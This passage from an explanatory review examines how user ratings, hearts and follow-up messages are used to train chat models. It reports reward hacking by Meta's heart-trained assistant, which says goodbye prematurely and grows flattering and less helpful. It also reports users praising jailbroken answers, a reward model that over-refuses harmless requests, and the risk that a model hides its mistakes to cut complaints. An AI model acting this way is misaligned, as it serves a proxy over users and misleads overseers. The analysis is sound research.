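Whether people scored or ranked the answers also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B. People compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When they ranked the answers, the score-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 points and the ranking-trained one by 11.2. When they scored the answers, the gains were 5 and 4.3 points. The ranking-trained model's lead disappeared under scoring, but with 553 test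 prompts, the last two figures are too close to show that it reversed.

A newer experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found much better agreement between scores and rankings. In it, 530 of the original PRISM participants talked to four models side by side, then ranked the conversations and scored them from 0 to 100. The conversation with the highest score was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. The two orders had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.57, so they agreed on nearly four in five pairs. Each person gave both judgements in one sitting with all four conversations in view, so this isn't a strict replication. But it suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from ties and from the way the researchers collected the ratings.

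Both methods also put the four models in the same order, but the scores detected a smaller difference. A model adapted to each participant's past preferences scored 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than one trained on everyone's preferences together. That difference was statistically significant, while the difference in first-place rankings was not. Such a small gap may not matter to users, but it shows that finer scores can make an experiment more sensitive when each person rates every model.

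In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges by rewriting the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This changed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, separate scores tied at least 85% of the time and direct comparisons at most 7%. The separate scores may have been less affected by style partly because coarse scales miss small differences of any kind.

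*MENLO* (2025) had AI judges grade how native-sounding answers were in 47 languages, on a five-point scale. The judges were more accurate when they saw two answers together and graded each, which improved results by up to 12.4% on a measure that gives every grade equal weight. The second answer gives the judge something to compare the first with. A chat product could also show users two answers and ask them to score each instead of picking a winner, but *MENLO* did not test whether this helps human users.

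### When the extra steps pay

A five-point scale takes more thought than a thumb, so some people who would tap a thumb may not bother with it. According to the information table, if scores spread evenly, the scale has to keep at least 75% of the people who would have tapped a thumb to collect as much information. If 90% of users give a 4 or 5, as in the second row, keeping 36% is enough. None of these studies measured how many users a longer scale would put off. A developer could measure this by showing a thumb to one random group and a five-point scale to another.

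With a longer scale, which users keep rating matters as much as how many do. If it mainly keeps those with strong opinions, scores will cluster at both ends and the rated answers will be even less typical. A thumb is probably the best choice for a permanent button under every answer, where each person rates rarely and the developer can't estimate cut-offs. More steps are easier to justify in an occasional survey of randomly chosen users, or in a test where the same people score several models. Even then, three steps may be enough, because if users spread evenly over them, each score gives 0.30 units of information, compared with 0.25 for an evenly split thumb and 0.32 for five evenly used steps.

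Adding points to the scale can't correct a mistaken opinion. Someone taken in by a confident but false answer will give it a 5, and if training uses regression or scaled losses, that 5 can outweigh a cautious 4 from someone who checked.

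## Can what users write next serve as a rating?

OpenAI used ChatGPT users' next messages to measure satisfaction, and developers can also train models on the thanks, complaints and repeated questions in those messages. In a complaint, a user can give details that a rating leaves out, such as where the mistake is and how to correct it. To train on these messages, a developer needs another model to find the reactions and classify each one as favourable or unfavourable. That model's errors add to the users' own.

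### Five kinds of reaction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' reactions into five kinds. They looked for them by hand in 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 chat models, and found 101:

| What the user does | For example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
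| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I meant Tuesday" | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Gives positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

About a third of the conversations contained at least one reaction, a far higher rate than any thumb or heart button has produced. The researchers then had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, find and classify the reactions. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the hand-marked ones, so its precision was 43% and its recall 58%. It did not confuse praise with complaints. From the 334,000 conversations in the collection that were long enough to contain a reaction, it extracted 173,859 examples, about 15 negative for each positive. At the measured precision, a person would have marked only about 75,000 of them.

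The categories were necessary. When the researchers instead prompted Mixtral to find signs of satisfaction and score them from 1 to 5, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched a passage marked by hand. It often picked the user's opening request, written before there was an answer to react to. Asking for a confidence score didn't help, because over 96% of the extracted cases got the top score.

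Training on the extracted reactions helped, but most of the gain came from learning to chat at all. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took a version of Mistral-7B with no chat training and fine-tuned it on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the result to the original model 78% of the time, and adding complaints with KTO raised this to 79%. Fine-tuning the original on randomly chosen chat answers instead gave 75%.

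### Is a follow-up question a complaint?

Later researchers have used better labelling models, but they don't agree on how much feedback there is. Several have studied WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations:

- Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 of them from WildChat. In those 34, they found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages.
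- In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, GPT-4o classified about 45% of follow-up messages as praise or as another attempt at the same request.
- For *WildReward*, a reward model from February 2026, an open model from OpenAI found positive or negative feedback in 18% of follow-up messages.
- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of conversations with more than one turn.

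The definitions differ as well as the samples. The 2024 taxonomy treats a request for clarification as negative, because the answer should have included the missing information, while *WildReward* counts a relevant follow-up question as positive, because it suggests that the user is engaged. The same question can therefore push a model in opposite directions, depending on the instructions its developer gave the labelling model. Requests for clarification can also be hard to tell apart from new questions. In one disputed case, a user asked a model how it worked, got a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new question. If interesting answers attract more questions like this, counting the questions as complaints penalises those answers.

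People can apply these categories fairly consistently. Two members of Liu's team agreed at a kappa of 0.74 when sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback, far above the agreement on interaction quality in the test of OpenAI's ChatGPT classifier. The labelling model, GPT-4o-mini, did much worse. With a prompt that included worked examples, it sorted 55% of messages correctly, up from 30% for the 2024 prompt. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of those it flagged did contain feedback. Shi and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4 nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, based on rubrics that earlier researchers had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings. Its labels agreed with human experts' labels at a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

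A reply is still hard to rate when the user writes nothing more. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) turns a product's logs into "resolved" and "unresolved" labels and leaves out cases where the user's silence is ambiguous. This avoids guessing but, as the paper acknowledges, introduces selection bias.

### Praise for the wrong answers

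Even a perfect labelling model would recover only what users approve of. Liu and colleagues scored the toxicity of 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each of two datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for answering improper requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these prompts were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to go further. Training on that praise would teach the model to comply with such requests.

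Few complaints were about refusals, which made up less than 3% of answers in each group, whether users praised the answers, criticised them or did neither. But the *WildReward* experiments show that even a few complaints about refusals can have a large effect.

*WildReward*, a paper from Tsinghua University, used a model to sort users' follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The model had to choose the neutral level unless there was strong evidence for another. The researchers later relabelled 12,310 neutral cases as positive because a nearby message on the same topic was positive, and dropped the other neutral cases. The model also checked whether complaints were about refusals that were in fact correct, and the researchers corrected 572 labels as a result. They then trained reward models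 by ordinal regression on the roughly 186,000 labelled answers that remained.

The 572 corrections affected only 0.3% of the data. The table shows how often the smaller reward model, with 4 billion parameters, picked the right answer in two safety tests:

| Test | With the corrections | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request, refusing is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless request, helping is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |

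Without the corrections, the reward model learned to score refusals low almost regardless of the request. The researchers emphasise the improvement in the first row, but the second row shows a drawback, since the corrected model favours refusing a harmless request 28% of the time. The corrections still raised average accuracy across the two tests from 63% to 81%. This is the clearest case so far of a few biased labels changing what a model learns.

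On other tests, the larger version, with 8 billion parameters, did well for a model trained without any human comparisons. It scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On the older RewardBench it scored 86.0%, lower than most of the eight. The researchers also used *WildReward* to pick the better and worse of a Llama model's own answers during DPO training. The Llama model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% using an older reward model. *WildReward* also predicted other WildChat users' reactions better than the other reward models did, but the labels for that test came from the same process as the training labels, so the test couldn't reveal errors they shared.

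An earlier experiment at Meta gives some reason to doubt the positive engagement level. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained classifiers on BlenderBot logs to predict different features of the user's next message, then used each classifier to pick the highest-scoring of 20 candidate replies. When the classifier predicted whether the user would reply at all, 24.5% of the chosen replies were controversial, compared with 17% for the ordinary BlenderBot. When it predicted a joyful reply of at least five words, 8.5% were. Human judges also rated the replies chosen for joy above the ordinary BlenderBot's, but not the replies chosen to get any response. A user who keeps writing may be interested or annoyed, so training on a label that doesn't distinguish the two can reward provocative replies.

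### Does the complaint help write a better answer?

All of these methods reduce a message to a label. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint adds anything. For each request that had led to a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers, one from scratch and one after reading the original answer and the complaint. The researchers then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the original requests with one set of new answers or the other. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer requests from real users. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

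| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

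Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but worse results than fresh answers on WildBench. When the complaints came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, they helped Vicuna but not Mistral on MT-Bench, and again did worse than fresh answers on WildBench. Training with KTO, using only whether the feedback was positive or negative, was worse still in most cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that such feedback is a noisy signal for training. They suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

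Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend disagree in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), which reports a similar comparison with newer models, using 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised every criticised answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

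When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it usually preferred the one written without feedback. For the large model, it chose that revision 55% of the time and the feedback-based one 33% of the time. Some of those choices could be reasonable, because both revisions might have fixed the problem. But even when only the feedback-based revision had fixed it, Gemini preferred that revision in just 34% of 215 cases for the large model and 54% of 274 cases for the small one.

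To find out why, they also planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping a cause with its effect or deleting a necessary step. The judge picked the original answer over its damaged copy at least 96% of the time, so it could detect the error when nothing else differed. But two revisions of the damaged answer differ in many ways. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the large model's planted error, the judge chose that revision in 54.6% of cases. Revisions without feedback contained a larger share of changes to tone, length and formatting, and the researchers conclude that the judge favoured these changes over the correction.

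When judging revisions, a model also tends to miss the errors it would miss when revising. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the planted error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. Users' complaints are most valuable for errors that a model can't fix unaided, so an automatic comparison undervalues the most useful feedback.

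### Feedback, method or judge?

The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. Human checks of whether a revision had resolved the issue agreed with the model's verdicts at a kappa of 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Those verdicts determined the 215 cases in which the judge "should" have preferred the feedback-based revision. If they were right in only half of these cases, the judge could have chosen the feedback-based revision in 55% of the genuine cases and 13% of the others, and the total would still be 34%. The check also measures whether a revision did what the user asked, so a revision that follows a mistaken complaint counts as a success. There is no human comparison of the revisions, because the annotators found the answers too long and technical to compare reliably.

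This experiment also used only 47.9% of the complaints, because a model had first discarded those that wouldn't apply to other people asking the same question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

Part of the dispute seems to concern how developers use complaints. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a pasta recipe. 900 are satisfied and say nothing, 60 ask for a vegan version, and 40 point out that the cooking time is wrong. If a developer trains a model on the 100 revised recipes, 60% of the training examples will be vegan, although only 6% of users wanted that. The complaints are accurate and the revisions are good, but the model learns to give everyone what a minority asked for. Training only on the 40 recipes with corrected cooking times would improve the recipe for everyone.

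Liu and colleagues did not filter out personal wishes, and they left the complaint out of the training prompt. In their own comparison on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a reward model scored the answer based on the complaint above the one written from scratch only 19% of the time when it saw just the original request, and 48% of the time when it also saw the complaint. Including the complaint removed most of the disadvantage, but the answers based on it still did no better than those written from scratch. In a similar test, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often did not choose answers adapted to users' feedback unless it had a checklist of what the user wanted. A checklist built from the feedback favours answers that follow it, so this result can't show that those answers were better in general.

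*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a way to avoid the vegan pasta problem. A model rewrites an answer after a user complains, and DPO training treats the rewrite as better than the original. The training prompt also includes a summary of what that user has wanted in past conversations, so the model can learn to make vegan recipes for vegans. OpenAI's o3 judged the trained models' answers using each user's history. The model trained on rewrites made after complaints beat the original ChatGPT answers 54.9% of the time, compared with 47.3% for a model trained on rewrites made from scratch. On AlpacaEval 2, which has no user history, the two models scored almost the same, at 35.2% and 34.7%, so the complaints seem to have mainly taught the model what the users who made them wanted.

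The same study also suggests that raw feedback is noisy. Training on the rewrites improved the model's win rate by only 2.5 points without quality filtering, compared with 23.4 points with it. The filter discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer. If reward models overlook corrections that only users can supply, the filter removes some of the most useful examples along with the bad ones.

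The evidence suggests that all three are at fault. Many complaints don't apply to other users, and training on them without the user's context applies one person's wishes to everyone. The planted errors show that the judge is also at fault, because the right answers were known in that test. They don't show that the judge caused Liu's poor WildBench results, since the 2026 experiment only revised answers and didn't train a model. A fairer test would be to train separate models on filtered complaints and on fresh answers, then grade both on tasks with checkable results, such as whether code runs.

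### Training without a label

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave out the labelling model and the rewriting. They use the policy itself to work out which parts of an answer the user's next message calls into question. After the user replies, they put that reply into the prompt and calculate how likely the policy would now be to write each token (a word or piece of a word) of its original answer. The training signal for a token is

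log( probability with the user's reply / probability without it )

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the policy gave the comma after YES a probability of 60%, which drops to 5% when the objection is added to the prompt. The signal for the comma is log(0.05/0.6), or −2.5, so training makes it less likely. If the probability of YES is unchanged, its signal is zero. A thumbs down would also have counted against the correct YES.

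If the user changes the subject instead, the reply hardly affects the probabilities, and the policy learns almost nothing from it. This makes the method fairly tolerant of unfiltered data. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
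|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general instructions) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |

The gains are modest, but a judge's preference for polished answers can't explain the improvement on IFEval, because programs check whether responses follow the instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at mathematics and code.

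This method also depends on how the policy interprets the reply, and it cannot separate honest feedback from manipulation. Praise for a jailbroken answer could make that answer more likely. The researchers suggest adding principles to the prompt about which feedback to follow, but did not test this.

Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has tried training on signals from live users. In an A/B test of an improved version of its Composer 1.5 model, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. The second measure helps check the first, because a model could also reduce complaints by making its mistakes harder to notice. Cursor warns that training on live use increases the risk of reward hacking.

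### What a thumbs down leaves out

The planted errors also make it possible to estimate how much information a complaint loses when a developer reduces it to a thumbs down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the feedback in their 2026 experiment and measured how often each model fixed the error:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
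| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling a model only that it was wrong, which gives it about as much information as a thumbs down, produced roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction and sometimes did harm. In a breakdown by type of error, Gemini fixed swapped causes and effects less often after this feedback (79.6%) than after none (84.8%), perhaps because it changed something that had been right.

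These figures describe revising one answer, but training on many ratings can recover some of what a single thumb lacks. A classifier trained on thousands of thumbs down can learn what the disliked answers have in common, though not a fact that none of the ratings contain, such as the correct cooking time. Of the 92 negative reactions in the 2024 hand count, only 13 pointed out an error and added nothing else. If a developer stores the other 79 as thumbs down, nobody can later tell a user who wanted a vegan recipe from one who found a mistake in the recipe.

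## What did Meta gain and lose by training on heart reactions?

A heart gives developers much less information than a written complaint. Han and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's assistant partly on users' hearts and gave them to randomly chosen users. Hearts rose by up to 28%, but the assistant became less helpful by Meta's own measure and began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking.

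### Why hearts?

The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. To compare candidate signals, they looked at which new users came back 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how many prompts each person sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

| First-day share that rises by 10 percentage points | Odds of coming back multiplied by |
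|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 |
| Thumbs up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs down | 0.93 |

If 30% of users would otherwise return, multiplying the odds by 1.08 gives 31.6%. Hearts had the strongest positive link, so Meta chose them.

This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring more people back. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, give the example of free time, which makes people watch more on a streaming service and keep their subscriptions. Similarly, someone who enjoys chatting with an AI may leave more hearts and return more often, whatever the model writes.

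A change can raise hearts and lower retention even if the users who leave hearts remain the most likely to return. This is known as the surrogate paradox. Suppose half of new users are enthusiasts, of whom 95% return, and half are undecided, of whom 40% return. A gushing tone raises the enthusiasts' heart rate from 0.15% to 0.25% of messages. The undecided users' heart rate stays at 0.05%, but only 38% of them now return. Across all new users, hearts rise from 0.10% to 0.15% of messages, and retention falls from 67.5% to 66.5%.

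The odds ratio is also for a rise of ten percentage points in the heart rate, which is a hundred times the average rate. The best model in Meta's test raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if the link were entirely causal, that increase would multiply the odds of retention by about 1.0002, taking retention from 30% to 30.005%. Detecting such a difference would require more than a billion users in each group.

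Past experiments would give better evidence. Bibaut and colleagues use many earlier A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, to estimate whether changes that move a short-term signal also move the long-term outcome. Meta had run such tests on at least ten earlier models, but Han and colleagues report only how well their classifier predicted hearts in those tests.

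### How well the classifier predicted hearts

The classifier was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It had an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations from after the training period, though some of that score may come from recognising topics that attract hearts.

The team also checked whether a model trained on single labels can choose between two answers. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and trained a classifier on what remained. Its accuracy on new comparisons was only 3% lower than that of a reward model trained on the full pairs. Like the KTO experiments, though, this test left out the effect of some requests being easier to satisfy than others.

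The most impressive result was a correlation of 0.95 between the classifier's scores and live users' reactions. The classifier scored ten models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and each model's average was compared with the change in the rate of heart reactions when users tried that model. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would reduce heart reactions, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

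Meta hadn't trained any of those ten models to get hearts, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model is trained to give answers that score highly.

### Two amounts of heart training

Meta started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. The policy generated four answers to each prompt, and the reward model for that set picked the best. The policy was then trained on that answer, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts varied.

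| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret, because adding the same number to every score would change them without changing which answers the reward model prefers. The differences between scores are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. By this estimate, the aggressive model's loss was noticeable but not dramatic, though the scores came from a reward model and no live users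 judged helpfulness.

The rise in safety violations is harder to assess. It was no larger when the weight on hearts tripled, and the paper doesn't give the number of test prompts. With 1,000 independent prompts per model, the margin of error for the difference would be about three percentage points, twice the observed rise.

The most visible change was that answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length changed by no more than 2%. The team had checked beforehand that the classifier's scores barely depended on length, which probably kept the training from making answers longer, a common side effect. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where they were already most common.

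### What a million prompts can detect

Each version answered at least a million prompts. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts would yield about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate model and 1,280 for the aggressive one. Chance typically makes two counts like these differ by about the square root of their sum, which is 46 for the first two. The moderate model's lead of 97 is 2.1 times that, giving a p-value of 0.034.

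The 95% confidence interval for the gain in heart reactions runs from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate model and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. The aggressive training therefore clearly increased hearts, while the moderate training's true gain may be almost zero or nearly twice what was measured.

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a simple rule for the size of each group:

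n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance of the measurement and δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. A test of this size has an 80% chance of finding such a difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a heart rate p, σ² is p(1 − p), so the number of prompts needed is almost inversely proportional to the heart rate:

| Relative increase to detect | Prompts per group at a 0.1% rate | Prompts per group at a 10% rate |
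|---|---|---|
| 28% | 204,000 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 14,400 |
| 5% | 6.4 million | 57,600 |
| 1% | 160 million | 1.4 million |

With a million prompts per group, Meta's test could reliably detect only increases in hearts of about 13% or more. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) also reports eight tests that were too small to measure effects on purchases, even with a median of 2.4 million users.

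Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find. In Meta's test, an increase had to reach about 9% to be statistically significant. If the moderate model's true gain were 5%, the test would have found a significant gain only about 20% of the time, and the estimate would then have been at least 1.8 times the true gain. Kohavi and colleagues examined an extreme case, a published test with 919 visits in which rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. Three new tests, each with about two to three million users, estimated gains below 1%.

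Meta's result is more believable than that one because the company trained the model specifically to get hearts and the higher weight produced a clear gain. But 9.7% could easily be an overestimate.

The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. Meta randomly assigned users to models but calculated the intervals as if every prompt were independent. A person who likes leaving hearts may leave several. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, show that when each user contributes m measurements, the variance grows by a factor of

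1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between measurements from the same user. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of just 0.02 would raise the variance by 18%, enough to push the moderate model's p-value slightly above 0.05. In a simulation by Deng and colleagues with users of very different activity levels, ignoring this problem gave a standard error of 0.0052 instead of 0.0090. Even an error that large would leave the aggressive model's gain significant.

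The breakdown by conversation type is even less certain. If hearts were spread evenly over ten types, each type would have only about 100 per model, and the margin of error for its gain would be about 30 percentage points.

### Why the model said goodbye

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one, so the classifier learned to score farewells highly.

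Choosing the best of several answers amplifies such a preference. If each answer has a 0.72% chance of containing "bye" and the classifier picks one that does whenever there is one, 2.8% of the chosen answers will contain it. This happens to match the aggressive model's final rate, although that rate came from many rounds of training that also used other rewards.

Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the assistant partway through a conversation, and the high-scoring answer was to say it had been nice chatting and wish the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive model said goodbye each time.

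Han and colleagues found this repetition only in the aggressive model and judged that the moderate one showed no visible reward hacking. But the moderate model had changed in the same way, though less obviously. Its use of "bye" had nearly tripled, and it asked far fewer questions.

The extra goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. They appeared in about 2% of the aggressive model's answers, and if those answers were twice as likely as average to get a heart, they raised the heart rate by about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone or closing remarks that didn't include the word "bye".

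### Why a good predictor was a flawed target

Training on predicted hearts can fail because the predictions stop being accurate, or because the hearts stop reflecting what the developer wants. Meta's classifier remained fairly accurate. Its average scores rose by 18% for the moderate model and 33% for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, but within the confidence intervals.

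The bigger problem was that training on hearts could teach the assistant to say goodbye more often without making users more satisfied. In an ordinary conversation, a satisfied user wraps up, the assistant says goodbye and the user leaves a heart. The user's satisfaction leads to both the goodbye and the heart. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes this problem as a causal failure, in which a measure and the real goal share a cause that optimising the measure doesn't affect.

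The 0.95 correlation couldn't reveal this. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, and reward hacking as optimising that proxy until the true reward is lower than it was at the start. By this definition, whether the aggressive model is a case of reward hacking depends on Meta's goal. The training worked if Meta wanted hearts, but it was reward hacking if Meta wanted answers that annotators find helpful, because the model ended up worse than the baseline on that measure.

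The classifier's low scores for some valid refusals show the same gap. The team tried to remove the offending examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward. *WildReward* reports much more success from correcting complaints about proper refusals. Hearts offer no such complaints to correct, since a refusal without a heart gets the same label as the 99.9% of other messages that got no heart.

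The classifier was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, even though users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. The team concluded that the classifier was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Meta's remedy was to lower the weight on hearts. This limits the damage but also gives up some of the gain, and the model still moves in the same direction. Han and colleagues also suggest stronger reward models, firmer constraints, better ways to inspect what training has changed, and other signals such as retention or trust.

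A stronger classifier could learn that a goodbye is welcome at the end of a conversation and out of place after gibberish. It would still learn that closing remarks attract hearts, because they do. More data may also bring limited gains. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

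where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed from the original policy. Going from one million comparisons to 100 million raises the limit set by the data by only about 15%. In their experiments, the labels came from the same large reward model that defined the true reward. The formula therefore describes the cost of having too little data, and a heart that rewards the wrong thing is an additional problem.

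Han and colleagues' proposed constraint looks more promising. It would reward hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. Their original training used separate prompt sets, so the helpfulness model didn't score the answers chosen for hearts. The constraint could rule out a goodbye in reply to gibberish before the classifier compares the remaining answers. But a warm, false answer would still pass if the helpfulness model missed the mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the right constraints.

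They propose penalising moves away from the original policy with the χ² divergence, which rises more steeply than KL when a rare behaviour becomes common. If we count only whether an answer contains "bye", a rise from 0.72% to 2.8% gives a KL divergence of 0.017 and a χ² divergence of 0.061. If the rate reached 28%, the divergences would be 0.79 and 10.4. In their experiments, including one with a language model, the χ² penalty often led to higher true reward. It would restrain a large rise in goodbyes more strongly than KL, though it penalises useful changes as well as harmful ones. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against a set of plausible rewards, so that it can't rely on the errors of just one.

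Adding retention would help detect a model that ends conversations too early, but retention is slow to measure, and Han and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, including Meta. The experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually go in the same direction, and that reversals are concentrated in certain areas, such as changes to content quality. When Facebook removed some quality controls for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. The experts concluded that nothing fully replaces a long experiment.

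### Later work on live signals

Another Meta team was more cautious about user ratings. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for social characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation, but judged such classifiers unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

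Some of their reasons closely match the heart study. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of conversations, where flattery and farewells are common. They also skipped the button when the assistant asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the classifiers favoured long answers over questions. The balance of positive and negative labels varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The classifiers also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages.

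Nie and colleagues therefore used annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They used predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation only to help rank candidate answers when selecting examples for fine-tuning. This limits how strongly training can optimise for a flawed signal, although choosing the top-ranked answers still favours those the classifier overrates.

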